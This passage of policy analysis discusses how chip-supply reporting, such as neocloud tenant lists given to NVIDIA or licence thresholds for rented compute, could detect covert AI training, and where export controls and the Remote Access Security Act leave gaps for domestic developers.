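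If the reports are right, most of the world's neoclouds will give NVIDIA lists of their planned tenants and the capacity each wants. No government has this information now. An unknown company that wanted 2,048 GPUs would stand out on such a list. But neoclouds hand over the lists before they get the chips, so a tenant who arrives a year later may never appear. The lists also depend on the neoclouds' honesty, and the published rule doesn't require NVIDIA to share them with the government.

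Governments could use the same approach against covert training by making chip supplies conditional on a licence, or at least a report, for every customer renting more than a certain amount of computing power, wherever it is headquartered. A threshold of 12 million TPP would cover anyone who rents at least about 333 B300s, which cost $21 million a year at current prices. Many legitimate companies spend that much, so a government would need either far more staff to handle the reports than BIS needs for Chinese customers alone, or a higher threshold that would miss a team like Arcee's.

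Covering chips inside the United States would also require a different law. Export controls apply when chips go abroad, and the Remote Access Security Act applies to access by foreigners, so neither covers a covert American developer that rents from an American data centre.
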